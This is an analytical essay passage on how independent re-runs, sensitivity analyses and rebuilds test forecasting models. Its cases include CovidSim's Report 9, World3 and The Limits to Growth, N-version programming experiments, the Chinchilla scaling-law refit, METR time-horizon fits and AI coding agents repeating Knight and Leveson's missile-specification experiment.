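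They also found that the input file for this scenario left out university closures, although *Report 9* describes the closures as covering all schools and three quarters of universities. Eglen's comparison could not have shown this, because Eglen and Ferguson used the same inputs, and their outputs would agree whether or not those inputs matched the write-up. Rice and colleagues mention the omission in passing, then write that closing schools and universities would lead to more deaths, even though the run behind that claim had not closed universities. An expert who commented for the Science Media Centre worried that people would apply the claim about universities to the outbreaks then under way on campuses.

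After re-running the code, the Edinburgh team compared the simulation with recorded deaths. They found that the best fit was probably an R0 between 3.0 and 3.5, higher than any value in *Report 9*, with an earlier start to the epidemic. They acknowledge that changing other parameters could also have made the model fit the data, and they don't blame Imperial for lacking figures that nobody had in early March.

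Three of the four authors had helped to port or test the released code, so they were closer to this program than to epidemiology. In their reply to readers, they say they "did not attempt to critique the model".

Even so, they drew a very different lesson from it, emphasising that a broad lockdown would relieve hospitals but lead to more deaths later, whereas Ferguson and colleagues had called for suppression. Roland Salmon, another reader who responded, found it striking that two teams with basically the same code and data could reach conclusions with such different policy implications.

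Most of the disagreement comes from what happens when the measures end. In the mitigation runs, schools reopen after three months, no vaccine arrives and the virus returns, so closing schools increases deaths. In the suppression runs, schools close again whenever intensive care admissions climb. With an R0 of 2.4, adding these closures to the other measures cuts deaths over two years from 85,000 to 8,700. Vaccines did arrive within the year, which favours the assumption in the suppression runs, but nobody could count on that in March.

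### Varying the inputs

The scientists who had re-run the original program spent most of their effort on a sensitivity analysis of the released version. They counted 940 input values, many of which, including a large set for vaccination, had no effect on COVID-19 runs. With advice from Imperial's developers, the team explored 60 of the rest and kept the 19 that affected the output most. They gave each a range of equally likely values, then ran the program 3,000 times for each of two suppression scenarios. Covering every combination would have been impossible, so their method took more samples along the inputs that changed the result and few along the others.

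*Report 9* gives 8,700 deaths for the stricter scenario, which used an R0 of 2.4 and the triggers in the table above. The new runs averaged almost twice as many deaths, and the distribution extended, with low probability, to five or six times as many. The inputs varied by about 20% around their averages, while the death toll varied by 61%, roughly three times as much. In the looser scenario, with an R0 of 2.6 and later triggers, the death toll varied by 39%.

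Three inputs accounted for about half of the variation in the stricter scenario and two thirds in the looser one: how far distancing reduced community contacts, how long people waited before isolating, and how long a newly infected person took to become infectious. The first two concern human behaviour, about which the modellers had little evidence. Before *Report 9*, they had warned the government's scientific advisers that a conclusion in favour of social distancing depended on its assumed effect on contacts.

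The engineers' complaints had drawn attention to the variation between runs with the same inputs but different random seeds. Predicted deaths varied by only around 5% between such runs, while reasonable changes to the inputs could multiply them several times over.

The wider range does not by itself overturn the case for suppression. Six times 8,700 is about 52,000, still far below the 250,000 deaths projected under the best mitigation package. But the team tested only suppression scenarios, so its results don't show how far the mitigation figure would have moved. It also held R0, the triggers and the equations fixed. Recorded deaths fell largely outside the projected ranges, and the stricter scenario clearly gave too few, which suggests that some of the larger errors came from things the team had not varied.

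The ranges were also judgement calls. For one household contact rate, the team set limits 20% above and below the default and acknowledged that 15% would have been as reasonable. Imperial's developers had advised on which inputs to include, so this check could also have missed an assumption they had never thought to question.

### Writing the program again

A group of mostly doctoral students at Oxford rewrote CovidSim in a cleaner form. *Epidemiological Agent-Based Modelling Software (Epiabm)* (Gallagher, Bouros and colleagues, 2022) describes two versions, one in Python for teaching and a faster one in C++. Automatic tests cover all of the code, which addresses a main complaint about the original. To compare Epiabm with CovidSim, the group used each to simulate an epidemic in Gibraltar, with about 34,000 people and 100 initial infections. Weekly cases peaked in mid to late April in both,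 and the curves for each age group broadly agreed.

This is some evidence that CovidSim's basic mechanisms worked as its author intended, but it is little help in judging *Report 9*. Simulating a territory that small does not test how an epidemic spreads across a country. *EpiGeoPop* (2023), which describes how developers later added interventions to Epiabm, notes that the first release had none. Epiabm also took its default parameter values from CovidSim, so an assumption about how much people transmit in school would have carried over unchanged.

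Rebuilding the model from the published literature proved harder. Saunders reports in *The Challenges of Replicating the Ferguson Model* that a Manchester team was about 37% of the way to a comparable model. The team had no specification to follow, publications left out details it needed, and some of the input data were difficult to obtain.

### Did anyone find a motive?

None of these checkers was looking for bias, but their results are relevant to the suspicion, common among opponents of lockdown, that Imperial had skewed the model towards alarming projections.

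Some of the choices in *Report 9* do favour strict measures. Ferguson and colleagues describe their assumptions about the measures as "largely conservative (i.e. pessimistic)", which makes mild measures look less adequate. They left out the economic and social costs of suppression, then called it the only viable strategy. They also reported in a table that closures could increase deaths, but did not explain this finding in the text.

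The Imperial team, however, stated openly that the assumptions were pessimistic and that it had ignored costs. A separate team at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) estimated 250,000 to 470,000 deaths in an unmitigated UK epidemic, and Imperial's figure is slightly above that range. The Imperial team also chose an R0 that proved too low, which it would have had little reason to do if it had wanted to frighten ministers.

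That last point is weaker than it looks, because a low R0 reduces the deaths expected if nobody acts but also makes suppression look easier. In Imperial's table, lowering R0 from 2.6 to 2.0 cuts deaths without measures by a quarter and deaths with all measures by more than half. Someone who suspected Imperial of overselling suppression could cite the same choice of R0 as evidence.

The doubling of estimated demand for intensive care did not by itself decide the report's conclusion, though its timing might also look suspicious. Ferguson and colleagues write that they had reached that conclusion only in the last few days, after the estimates doubled and the health service became surer of its limits. Under the earlier estimate, the best mitigation package would still have needed at least four times the available beds, instead of eight.

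## Rebuilding a model from its description: World3 and The Limits to Growth

World3, the computer model behind the 1972 bestseller *The Limits to Growth*, has a technical book that sets out its equations, whereas the Manchester team that tried to rebuild CovidSim had no specification to follow. Programmers have used the book to rewrite World3 in at least four languages. But the book appeared more than two years after the bestseller, when the popular press had largely turned to other subjects.

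The work began with the Club of Rome, a private group of about 75 people from 25 countries who worried about the world's long-term problems. In June 1970 its members heard a talk by Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Forrester had invented system dynamics, a way of simulating companies and cities as networks of feedback loops. Within weeks he had a rough model of the world, which he expanded into World2 and published in *World Dynamics* (1971). Meanwhile his colleague Dennis Meadows led a team of 17 that built a larger version, World3. *Limits to Growth Revisited* (Hecox, 1976) reports that the Volkswagen Foundation funded World3 with a grant of $250,000.

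### Stocks, tables and delays

World3 simulates the years 1900 to 2100 in five sectors: population, agriculture, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources. Each sector contains stocks, which are quantities that build up or run down, and flows, which change them. At every time step the program calculates:

new stock = old stock + time step × (inflow − outflow)

Births add to the population and deaths reduce it. Investment adds to industrial capital, and wear reduces it. The resource stock, a single quantity that covers everything from oil to building stone, has an outflow but no inflow. Hayes (2012), in *Computation and the Human Predicament*, counted about 150 equations in World3, of which only 12 update stocks and 21 set flows. The rest calculate things like the effect of food and pollution on life expectancy. Together the equations need more than 400 constants, table entries and starting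 values.

Many of these numbers are in lookup tables, which give the output for a few inputs, and the program draws straight lines between those points. The most important table in the standard run, the modellers' business-as-usual case, sets how much industrial capital must go into obtaining resources as the easy deposits run out. The model also has an alternative table for scenarios in which resources are easier to reach, and Wolfram's *Scenario_1* lists its values.

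| Resources remaining | 60% or more | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital needed, standard table | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Capital needed, easier access | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 100% |

With 45% of resources left, the standard table gives 15%.

A rough calculation shows how this table ends growth. In the model, three dollars of capital produce one dollar of output a year, 43% of output goes to consumption, and capital lasts 14 years on average. Suppose agriculture and services take another 20% of output. Industry then reinvests the remaining 37%, which adds 12.3% a year to its capital, while wear removes 7.1%, so capital grows by 5.2% a year. But capital used to obtain resources produces nothing else, so once it reaches 42% of the total, investment only just replaces wear, and above that share industry shrinks. The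 share reaches 42% with about a third of the resources left on the standard table, and with about 7% left on the alternative table.

In the full model, the decline of industry then deprives farms of machinery and people of health services. Population keeps growing for a while because of delays. Health services, pollution and changes in the family size that people want all act with 20-year delays. For health services, the program moves the effective level a twentieth of the way towards the actual level each year, so if services halved overnight, only about two thirds of the drop would be affecting life expectancy after 20 years. By the time deaths rise, the population is far larger than the shrunken economy can support.

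The standard run overshoots and collapses before the middle of this century. Doubling the initial resources does not prevent the collapse, because the extra industrial output causes a pollution crisis a few decades later. Even without pollution, the extra resources would delay the collapse only briefly. A stock that would last 250 years at today's rate of use lasts about 60 if use grows by 4% a year, and a stock twice as large lasts about 76.

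### A bestseller without equations

*The Limits to Growth* came out on 2 March 1972 with a symposium at the Smithsonian Institution and a public relations campaign. It contained graphs and conclusions but not the model. The 637-page documentation, *Dynamics of Growth in a Finite World*, followed in 1974. Until then, most critics had only the popular book and Forrester's account of World2, though the Meadows team gave drafts of the technical report to a few groups.

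Hecox found no public explanation for the delay and thought it exposed the team to accusations that they had revised the model to pre-empt critics. François Cellier, who later translated the model into the simulation language Modelica, is more charitable. In his notes to Wolfram's *World3*, he writes that Meadows never tried to hide the model, but wanted to reach as many readers as possible and equations would have put them off. This explains why the popular book omitted the equations, but not why the technical book took so long.

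Forrester had published World2 in full, which, as Wolfram notes, made his results easy to reproduce. The first critics to run a model therefore used World2, which was older and simpler than World3. They could reasonably expect their findings to apply to World3 too, since Hecox judged that Forrester's book and *The Limits to Growth* shared the same essential structure and conclusions.

### Changing the assumptions

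In August 1972, five months after *The Limits to Growth* appeared, Robert Boyd published a short note on World2 in *Science*. He added technology as a variable and replaced Forrester's assumptions with those of a technological optimist, and the model no longer predicted collapse. Boyd argued that the model's output reflected whichever view of technology the modeller had put into it, so it could not settle the argument between optimists and pessimists. He did not offer his own result as a better forecast. In *Nature* the same month, Oerlemans, Tellings and de Vries let society respond to its problems and also got a more hopeful result.

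The economist William Nordhaus attacked World2 in a 1973 paper subtitled "Measurement Without Data". He complained that "not a single relationship or variable is drawn from actual data" (quoted in MacroBusiness' *Dr Keen*, 2020). He also reran the model with different assumptions about population, technology and the substitution of one resource for another, and the results changed dramatically.

Forrester, Low and Mass (1974), in *The debate on World dynamics*, replied that Nordhaus had judged parts of the model in isolation. He had compared single equations for population with figures from real countries, although in the model food, crowding and pollution affect births and deaths at the same time as income does. This is a fair technical point, because an equation that holds everything else constant need not match data in which everything else varies. But it does not answer the complaint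 about evidence. Forrester had based some of his relationships on intuition, and his main test of them was whether the model followed the historical record from 1900 to 1970.

The most thorough early critique came from the Science Policy Research Unit at the University of Sussex, one of the groups that had a draft of the technical report. In *Models of Doom* (1973), the Sussex researchers went through World3 sector by sector and objected, for instance, to combining all pollutants into one variable. They then ran the model with technology that improved every year, so that people found or recycled more resources and controlled pollution a little better. When the improvements were fast enough and covered every sector, the collapse was put off indefinitely.

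The MIT team had also tested optimistic assumptions about technology, but mostly as one-time improvements. In its most optimistic case, pollution fell to a quarter of its 1970 level and could fall no further. If output grows by 4% a year, it cancels out a fourfold improvement in 35 years, but it never overtakes technology that also improves by 4% a year. The Sussex and MIT runs therefore rest on different assumptions about whether technology can keep improving exponentially for as long as the economy grows exponentially. Rerunning the model cannot settle this, because it is a judgement about the world.

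The Meadows team answered in a chapter of the same volume. It had already called technological optimism "the most common and the most dangerous reaction" to its findings, arguing that technology relieves the symptoms of growth without removing the cause.

The Sussex group also ran the model backwards in time and objected that it produced an impossible history. This is a weak test, because even a correct model would produce nonsense when run backwards. In World3, half of any persistent pollution disappears in about a year and a half at 1970 levels. Over that time, a small error in the pollution stock halves when the model runs forwards but doubles when it runs backwards. After 30 years in reverse, the error has grown about a millionfold. A fair backcast starts in 1900 and runs forwards, as the MIT team's did.

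Meadows relied on that backcast. *Doomsday, Says MIT Computer, May Be Just 100 Years Away* (Creative Computing, 1976) reports his argument that the numbers were good because the model fitted the trends from 1900 to 1970. The model does fit those trends, but this is weak evidence because growth was fairly steady in those decades, and a simple exponential curve would match it too. The dispute is about what happens when growth stops.

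### Three changes of 10%

After the documentation was released, two South African researchers, Vermeulen and De Jongh, made the most damaging discovery about World3. In *Parameter sensitivity of the Limits to Growth world model* (1976), they made small changes to the model's parameters to find the most sensitive ones, then changed several together. Changing three parameters by 10% each in 1975 averted the collapse of population.

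The three parameters all concern industry: how much capital it takes to produce a unit of output, what share of output people consume, and how long capital lasts. In the rough calculation above, making the first two 10% higher and the third 10% lower cuts the share of output reinvested from 37% to 32.7%. Investment then adds 9.9% a year to capital while wear removes 7.9%, so growth drops from 5.2% a year to 2%. Industry takes about 35 years to double instead of about 14, and resources last much longer. Growth changes this much because it is a small difference between two larger numbers, so modest errors in each can alter it a lot.

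*Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013) overstates this result when it concludes that the MIT team had to tune its parameters to get the published collapse. Vermeulen and De Jongh showed that some nearby values give a different future, which is also true of many models that nobody has tuned. Because the changes take effect in 1975 in their run, there are two ways to interpret it. If the original values were wrong, the forecast of collapse was fragile. If they were right and the world changed its behaviour in 1975, the run shows that slower industrial growth, which is roughly what *The Limits to Growth* recommended, prevents a collapse.

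Lane (2019), in *New Truths Begin as Heresies*, offers another defence, insisting that neither World2 nor World3 was a forecast. On this view, the models offered insight into how growth behaves in a finite world, and the exact dates never mattered. This answers complaints about the year in which a variable peaks, but it is less help against Vermeulen and De Jongh, whose changes altered the general pattern as well as the timing. It is also hard to reconcile with how the modellers used their results. Meadows and his colleagues wrote that they did not expect further revisions to alter their broad conclusions substantially, and Forrester recommended to a congressional committee that the country curtail investment in industry and food production. Allen (1975), in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, examined two modifications of the world model and concluded that Meadows and Forrester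 generally overstated its fitness for policy.

### Writing World3 again

None of these critics needed to write World3 from its description. Programmers did that later, when they wanted a copy that ran on modern machines. Hayes translated the original program, which the 1974 book prints, line by line into JavaScript. Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros (2019), in *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model*, rewrote it in C++ and plotted their standard run over the printed one. They judged the match good enough and attributed the remaining gap mainly to the poor quality of the old graphs. Crescenzi et al. (2024), in *WorldDynamics.jl*, wrote a Julia version that replicates all the figures in the books on World2 and World3, and those for Forrester's first sketch.

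Compared with the CovidSim case, these rebuilds succeeded easily because the documentation gave the programmers the equations, tables and starting values, so they had little to guess. They still found two kinds of discrepancy.

Charles Vanwynsberghe and Matthieu Barreau, who wrote the Python version PyWorld3, warn in *The World3 model revisited in Python* that the 1974 model, which the technical book describes, has some different parameters and a slightly different structure from the one behind the 1972 bestseller. Their output "compares well" with the graphs in the technical book, but someone who follows that book exactly will not get exactly the 1972 model. Hecox was therefore right to suspect that the team revised the model before documenting it, but slight revisions that left the collapse in place are poor evidence that the team was trying to disarm critics.

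The second comes from the arithmetic. The original program and the 2004 edition that Cellier translated both moved forward in fixed time steps. Cellier's version varies the step size, which changes the curves a little. He found that rounding had a larger effect. The software Meadows used in 2004 stored some quantities, such as population, as whole numbers and others to two decimal places, and the resulting error was "quite noticeable". Cellier decided not to reproduce it, so his results differ from the published ones partly because he solved the same equations more accurately.

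Strictly speaking, Cellier re-coded the model rather than rebuilding it. Meadows sent him the 2004 program on a CD. The code had no comments, so Cellier worked out what each part did from its long variable names. Jørgen Randers, another member of the original team, gave him the information he needed to reproduce the scenarios. Baucher's *Pydynamo* presents software that converts code from the original language into Python and runs all the scenarios of the updated model. Baucher borrowed some functions from PyWorld3, so agreement between the two is not fully independent confirmation.

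None of these programmers reports an error that would invalidate the standard run. But when Hayes went through the equations, he found choices he had missed in two earlier encounters with the model. World3 calculates life expectancy by multiplying the effects of food, health services, pollution and crowding, and limits the result to between 20 and 80 years. If it added the effects instead, a total failure of one factor would lower life expectancy far less. The table that links health services to life expectancy also changes in 1940, so the simulated curve jumps that year. Hayes does not call either choice wrong, but he had not known about them, and few readers of the popular book could have.

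### A million runs

All the other findings from later work came from altering a running copy of the model. Heath and colleagues ran theirs a million times with randomly varied inputs. By 2030, the population estimates in the middle 90% of runs spanned 3.76 billion people, more than half the standard run's peak of about seven billion. Yet more than 95% of runs had nearly the same shape, with growth followed by decline, and runs without a collapse were rare.

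This result is consistent with Vermeulen and De Jongh's, although the two seem to conflict. They removed the collapse by changing three parameters, each in the direction that slowed industry. If each parameter varied independently with a standard deviation of 10%, all three would move at least 10% in the required directions in only about one run in 250. Other combinations would also remove the collapse, but random errors mostly cancel out.

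Heath and colleagues assumed that the errors were independent, but errors in one team's judgement calls rarely are. They centred every range on the value the MIT team had chosen, so their sampling would not reveal whether that team had consistently chosen pessimistic values. For parameters with little data, Heath and colleagues also had to choose the width of the range themselves, and they describe those widths as essentially arbitrary.

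They do point out that World3 has no renewable resources, a structural choice that matters more than most of the parameters. An economy that runs on a stock with no inflow must eventually shrink, so the model is, in their words, "nearly guaranteed" to produce a collapse. They cite another group's energy model that includes renewables and still turns down after 2060, so adding renewables to World3 might not remove the collapse. Randomly varying World3's existing inputs could not test whether it would.

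Re-fitting has the same limitation. In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Nebel and colleagues adjusted the parameters of the updated World3 to match recent data as closely as possible. The model still overshot and collapsed, with most peaks somewhat higher and a few years later. This is evidence against the claim that the collapse depended on out-of-date numbers, but it doesn't address the Sussex group's objection to the way the model treats technology. Heath and colleagues found that by about 2017 the world's population was 11% above the standard run, while food and industrial output per person had followed it well. Far more of the non-renewable resources remained than the model predicted, and their depletion is what ends growth in the standard run. *Sustainability Risks under Lotka-Volterra Dynamics* (2025) still lists the model's sensitivity to small changes in parameters and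 starting conditions among the objections to it.

### The critics' own leanings

The early critics also made choices, and most of their changes made the forecasts more optimistic. The Sussex researchers studied science and innovation, so they knew about technical progress and had a reason to think it important. But the one-sidedness of their changes is weak evidence of their motives, because the MIT team had already published the pessimistic case. To show that a conclusion is insecure, a critic needs only one reasonable set of assumptions that overturns it.

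Boyd is the hardest to accuse, because he openly said he was putting in an optimist's beliefs. Vermeulen and De Jongh also tried their changes in the opposite direction, which speeds up industrial growth. The MIT team also tested in both directions. WorldDynamics' *Source code documentation* lists tests from the 1974 book in which the team raised its estimate of potential farmland by 35% and lowered it by 25%, and others that paired optimistic with pessimistic assumptions about soil erosion and air pollution. These tests were worth publishing, but they came too late for the people who argued about the model in 1972.

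Some critics made careless errors that supported their case. Three economists who reviewed *The Limits to Growth* for the *New York Times* in 1972 wrote that all simulations based on the model ended in collapse. Graham Turner points out in an article reposted by Pelican Web that this was false. The book included runs in which population and capital levelled off, so anyone could have checked the claim without a computer.

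Keen (2020) makes a more serious charge against Nordhaus. He argues that Nordhaus's later work on the economics of climate change fails the standard of evidence Nordhaus had set for Forrester. Keen is a fierce opponent of that work, so his account needs checking too. Even if Keen is right, Nordhaus's criticism of World2 could still be correct, since Forrester's equations had too little data behind them. But demanding data from Forrester and not from himself would be a sign of motive, which rebuilding World2 could not have revealed.

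## What a second, independent version can prove

Baucher's version of World3 shares some code with PyWorld3, but two versions of a model can share other things as well, and each brings its own kind of mistake. Using the toy model of AI timelines as an example:

| What the versions share | A mistake that could be in both |
|---|---|
| Code | A borrowed function uses the natural logarithm where the formula needs base two |
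| Data | The starting horizon comes from unrepresentative tasks |
| Assumptions | Both keep the doubling time constant, but progress is speeding up |
| People | Both programmers learned the same misconception in the same course |
| Funding | Both teams set a low milestone because their funder wants an early date |

Someone who rebuilds a model usually writes new code but keeps most of the original data and assumptions, as Epiabm's programmers did with CovidSim's default values. Sharing a funder is unlikely to lead two programmers to write the same wrong formula, but a funder could easily choose two teams that lean the same way on judgement calls.

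When two teams work separately and get the same answer, people trust it because it could be wrong only if both teams went wrong in the same way, which seems unlikely. This reasoning holds only if the versions fail independently, meaning that an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely.

Suppose two versions each have a 10% chance of being wrong, and when both are wrong, their answers match one time in ten. If they fail independently, they agree on the right answer 81% of the time and on a wrong one 0.1% of the time, so agreement cuts the chance of error from 10% to about 0.1%. But if half of each version's risk comes from an ambiguous sentence in the description, which has a 5% chance of misleading both teams in the same way, agreement cuts the chance only to about 5%. More versions built from the same description would not lower it further.

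### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Some engineers use N-version programming to keep people safe. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and follows the majority. This method relies on the versions failing independently, an assumption that Knight and Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

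Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program used simulated radar data to calculate whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran the programs that passed 200 random tests on a million more, comparing 241 outputs per test with those of a trusted program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed fewer than 1% of the tests.

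If the programs fail independently at rates p₁ to p₂₇, the chances that none fails and that exactly one fails on a given test are:

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

If the programs fail independently, two or more fail the same test with probability 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the probability that none fails and P₁ that exactly one does. The measured failure rates imply about 126 such tests in a million, but there were 1,255. One program from Virginia failed 323 tests and one from California failed 936. By chance they would have had less than one failure in common, but the Californian program failed all 323 tests that the Virginian one did.

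The shared mistakes were mostly subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. Others tested whether three points lay on a line by checking for an angle of zero, but forgot to check for 180 degrees. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the common mistakes. Knight and Leveson suggest that debugging may remove a programmer's unusual errors and leave the ones that many people make. If so, published models, which their authors have already debugged, would be especially prone to shared errors.

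*Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes a later experiment with more encouraging results. Extensive testing of 20 programs uncovered 61 faults, fewer than 12% of them correlated. Most of the shared faults were trivial, and both of the difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification. Good testing can evidently remove many common mistakes, but it is less likely to catch a misreading that the tester shares. Forecasting models rarely have a specification as careful as the one used in either experiment.

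### Nine seismic packages

Disagreement between versions can be more useful to a checker than agreement. In *The T-Experiments*, Hatton (1997) describes a study he published with Andy Roberts in 1994 that compared nine software packages oil companies use to process seismic recordings. Competing companies had written the packages separately in Fortran, largely from the same published mathematics. Hatton and Roberts gave every package the same data and the same settings, which they defined in a 46-page document.

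The packages agreed to within 0.001% after reading in the data. By the time a geologist would interpret the output, they differed by around 100%, and agreement had fallen from six significant figures to one. Hatton warns that differences of this size could lead a company to drill a $20 million well in the wrong place. Hardware explains little of the gap, because one package's results agreed to four significant figures when it was run on different machines.

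Hatton and Roberts reported several of the discrepancies to the developers. Each time, the developers found a fault, and correcting it removed the discrepancy. These companies had quality systems and written testing policies, yet the faults had been there for some time. The disagreement between packages was also non-random. In *How Reliable is Scientific Software?*, Wilson (2021) interprets this as a sign that developers of different packages make similar mistakes. A majority of packages could therefore share the same error.

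Because the settings were fixed, differences between packages pointed to mistakes. When each team makes its own choices, differences can instead reflect those choices. Wilson also describes a 2021 project in which Martin Schweinsberg and 178 co-authors had analysts test the same two hypotheses on the same data but let them define the variables. One hypothesis concerned professional status, which an analyst could measure by job title, institutional ranking or citations. Even after the organisers excluded analyses with statistical errors, the remaining 29 varied widely, and some found significant effects in opposite directions. A rebuild of this kind can show readers how different judgement calls change the result.

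### Refitting the Chinchilla law

AI forecasters often use scaling laws, which predict how well an AI model will perform from its size and the amount of data used to train it. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained over 400 language models and fitted this one, named after their model Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's error in predicting text, N is the number of weights in the model and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became. DeepMind estimated the best balance between model size and training data in three ways, and the third, which used this equation, gave a different answer from the other two.

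Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to find out why in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They worked at Epoch AI, a research group whose own forecasts used the law. They could not get DeepMind's data, so they reconstructed it from a published graph and fitted the equation again. DeepMind's fitted equation matched the reconstructed data poorly. Its confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs, when DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

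The main cause was that DeepMind had averaged the errors across data points instead of adding them up, as one of the DeepMind authors explained to the Epoch team. This made the value being minimized much smaller, so the improvement from each step soon fell below the fitting program's stopping threshold and the search ended early. When the Epoch team made the same mistake on purpose, it reproduced the published law exactly. DeepMind had also rounded the printed values enough to bias predictions. With both problems fixed, the third method agreed with the other two. DeepMind had nothing obvious to gain from the averaging mistake, since it made the paper's own results inconsistent.

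*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) later used a program to read 115 points from one of DeepMind's graphs. Its interval was more than 40 times as wide as DeepMind's and closely agreed with Epoch's, and it confirmed that model size and data should grow together. But both refits depend on DeepMind's training runs, so a fault in those runs would affect both. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues provide stronger support in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) because they trained their own models. They reproduced an older scaling law that conflicted with Chinchilla and traced the conflict to three details of how its creators counted computation and trained their models. After they corrected these, their results matched Chinchilla's.

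The slip could change a forecast substantially. Epoch's "Direct Approach" uses the law to estimate when AI will write scientific papers that people cannot distinguish from human ones. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024) reports that putting Epoch's corrected values into one version of that model moved the median date for transformative AI from 2054 to 2044. The report presents this as a rough indication, not an updated forecast.

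Judgement calls made a larger difference. The median in Epoch's interactive version moved from 2033 to 2076 when human judges were assumed to be only two to five times slower than ideal ones at spotting AI text. The correction also involved a judgement call, because Epoch left out five outlying points. Restoring them raised B from about 2,100 to 12,500 and brought the forecast dates much closer.

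### A forecast with eight parameters

Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's original time-horizon paper, went beyond refitting another group's model, the AI Futures model, and replaced most of it. He found the model complex and too sensitive to a parameter that controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is quicker than the last, as in one version of the toy model. Changing this parameter alone could move the predicted date of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

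Kwa spent about 15 hours on the simpler model that METR published in February 2026. It does not use time horizons at all and has two main equations:

growth of S = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

Here S is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of human research labour, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. E is the level of C × S at which AI can do half of those tasks. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and computing power, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder. People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, so each remaining task gets twice as much human labour when f is 50% and 100 times as much when f is 99%. This speeds up research, which raises S, and a higher S raises f.

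v determines how fast automation follows from better AI. Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, so going from 50% to 99% automation requires C × S to grow about a thousandfold at the low end and about 240-million-fold at the high end. His note gives the median date for 99% automation as late 2032, then as mid-2032 further down.

Kwa thinks his result suggests that the AI Futures model's conclusions are fairly robust to simplification. It shows that a date in the early 2030s doesn't depend on the 25 extra parameters or on accelerating time horizons. But the two models are far from independent. Kwa's figures for computing power after 2030 approximate those of AI Futures, and he describes his parameter values as educated guesses based on other timeline models and on asking around. If computing power grows more slowly than both models assume, both forecasts will probably be too early. Kwa thinks he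 probably can't test his model on earlier years, because AI did little of this research before 2025.

Kwa's note is still useful because readers can see whether his judgement calls lengthen or shorten the forecast. He lists where his model's structure differs from the AI Futures model and points out the one difference that shortens the forecast, which is how labour and computing power combine.

### METR's curve-fitting mistake

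In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting software, which penalized steep curves and so made every AI model's success curve a little too shallow. METR says the correction lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%. It doesn't name the person who found the mistake, either in this explanation or in the update log on its results page. It could have been an outsider, since METR had put its analysis code online.

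METR then tried other ways of analysing the same results, several of which mattered more than the mistake.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% time horizons |
|---|---|
| Correct the penalty | Up to 20% lower for recent models |
| Fit a different reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Use only unpublished tasks | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for others |
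| Adjust for errors in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% is possible |
| Draw a different sample of tasks | Often up to twice as high or half as high |

In the toy model, lowering the starting horizon by 20% delays the milestone by a third of a doubling, or one to two months. Halving it delays the milestone by only one doubling. An outside refit, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, shows that the shape of future growth matters far more. It treats METR's tasks like exam questions of varying difficulty and finds a doubling time of 4.3 months, close to METR's own estimate. But four different growth curves fit the results equally well. For tasks that would take a person 125 years, steady doubling gives an average date of July 2032 and an accelerating curve gives December 2029. A curve that levels off almost never reaches tasks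 of that length.

Kwa replied that METR's data go back to 2019 and that some of the curves would probably fit the earlier years badly. The outside analyst added those years and found that the curves still fitted about equally well. The refit supports METR's calculation, but it also shows how much a forecast depends on the choice of curve, which the data don't settle.

The same refit put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 80% success below one minute, compared with METR's estimate of about 15 minutes. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. The statistician suspected that the two refits handled task lengths differently when those lengths were estimated rather than timed. The statistician recalled that people had completed timed attempts at only about five of the 30 longest tasks. All these analyses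 use METR's task lengths, so agreement between them could not have shown that the lengths were right.

### AI agents as rebuilders

AI agents can now do much of the work of checking a published analysis. *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* (2026) used a replication agent to find the data and code behind business papers and write a description of each analysis for a program to run. Of 92 eligible study designs, 41 had usable data, and the project re-estimated 40 of those. Most of the other 51 had disguised data or had left out data the analysis needed. For papers like these, access to data now seems to be a bigger obstacle than labour. However, the agent worked from the original authors' files, so any error in preparing the data would carry over into the new estimates.

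Using several different AI models may not solve the problem of shared mistakes. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment. They gave the missile specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, AI model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. In a million further tests, 27 programs never failed. Two or more failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. In 87 of 158 pairs of faulty programs from different coding tools, both programs failed on exactly the same tests.

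Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points are almost in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation is convincing for a dispute over how to compare angles, but the circle mistake looks more like the misunderstandings of geometry that Knight and Leveson found among students.

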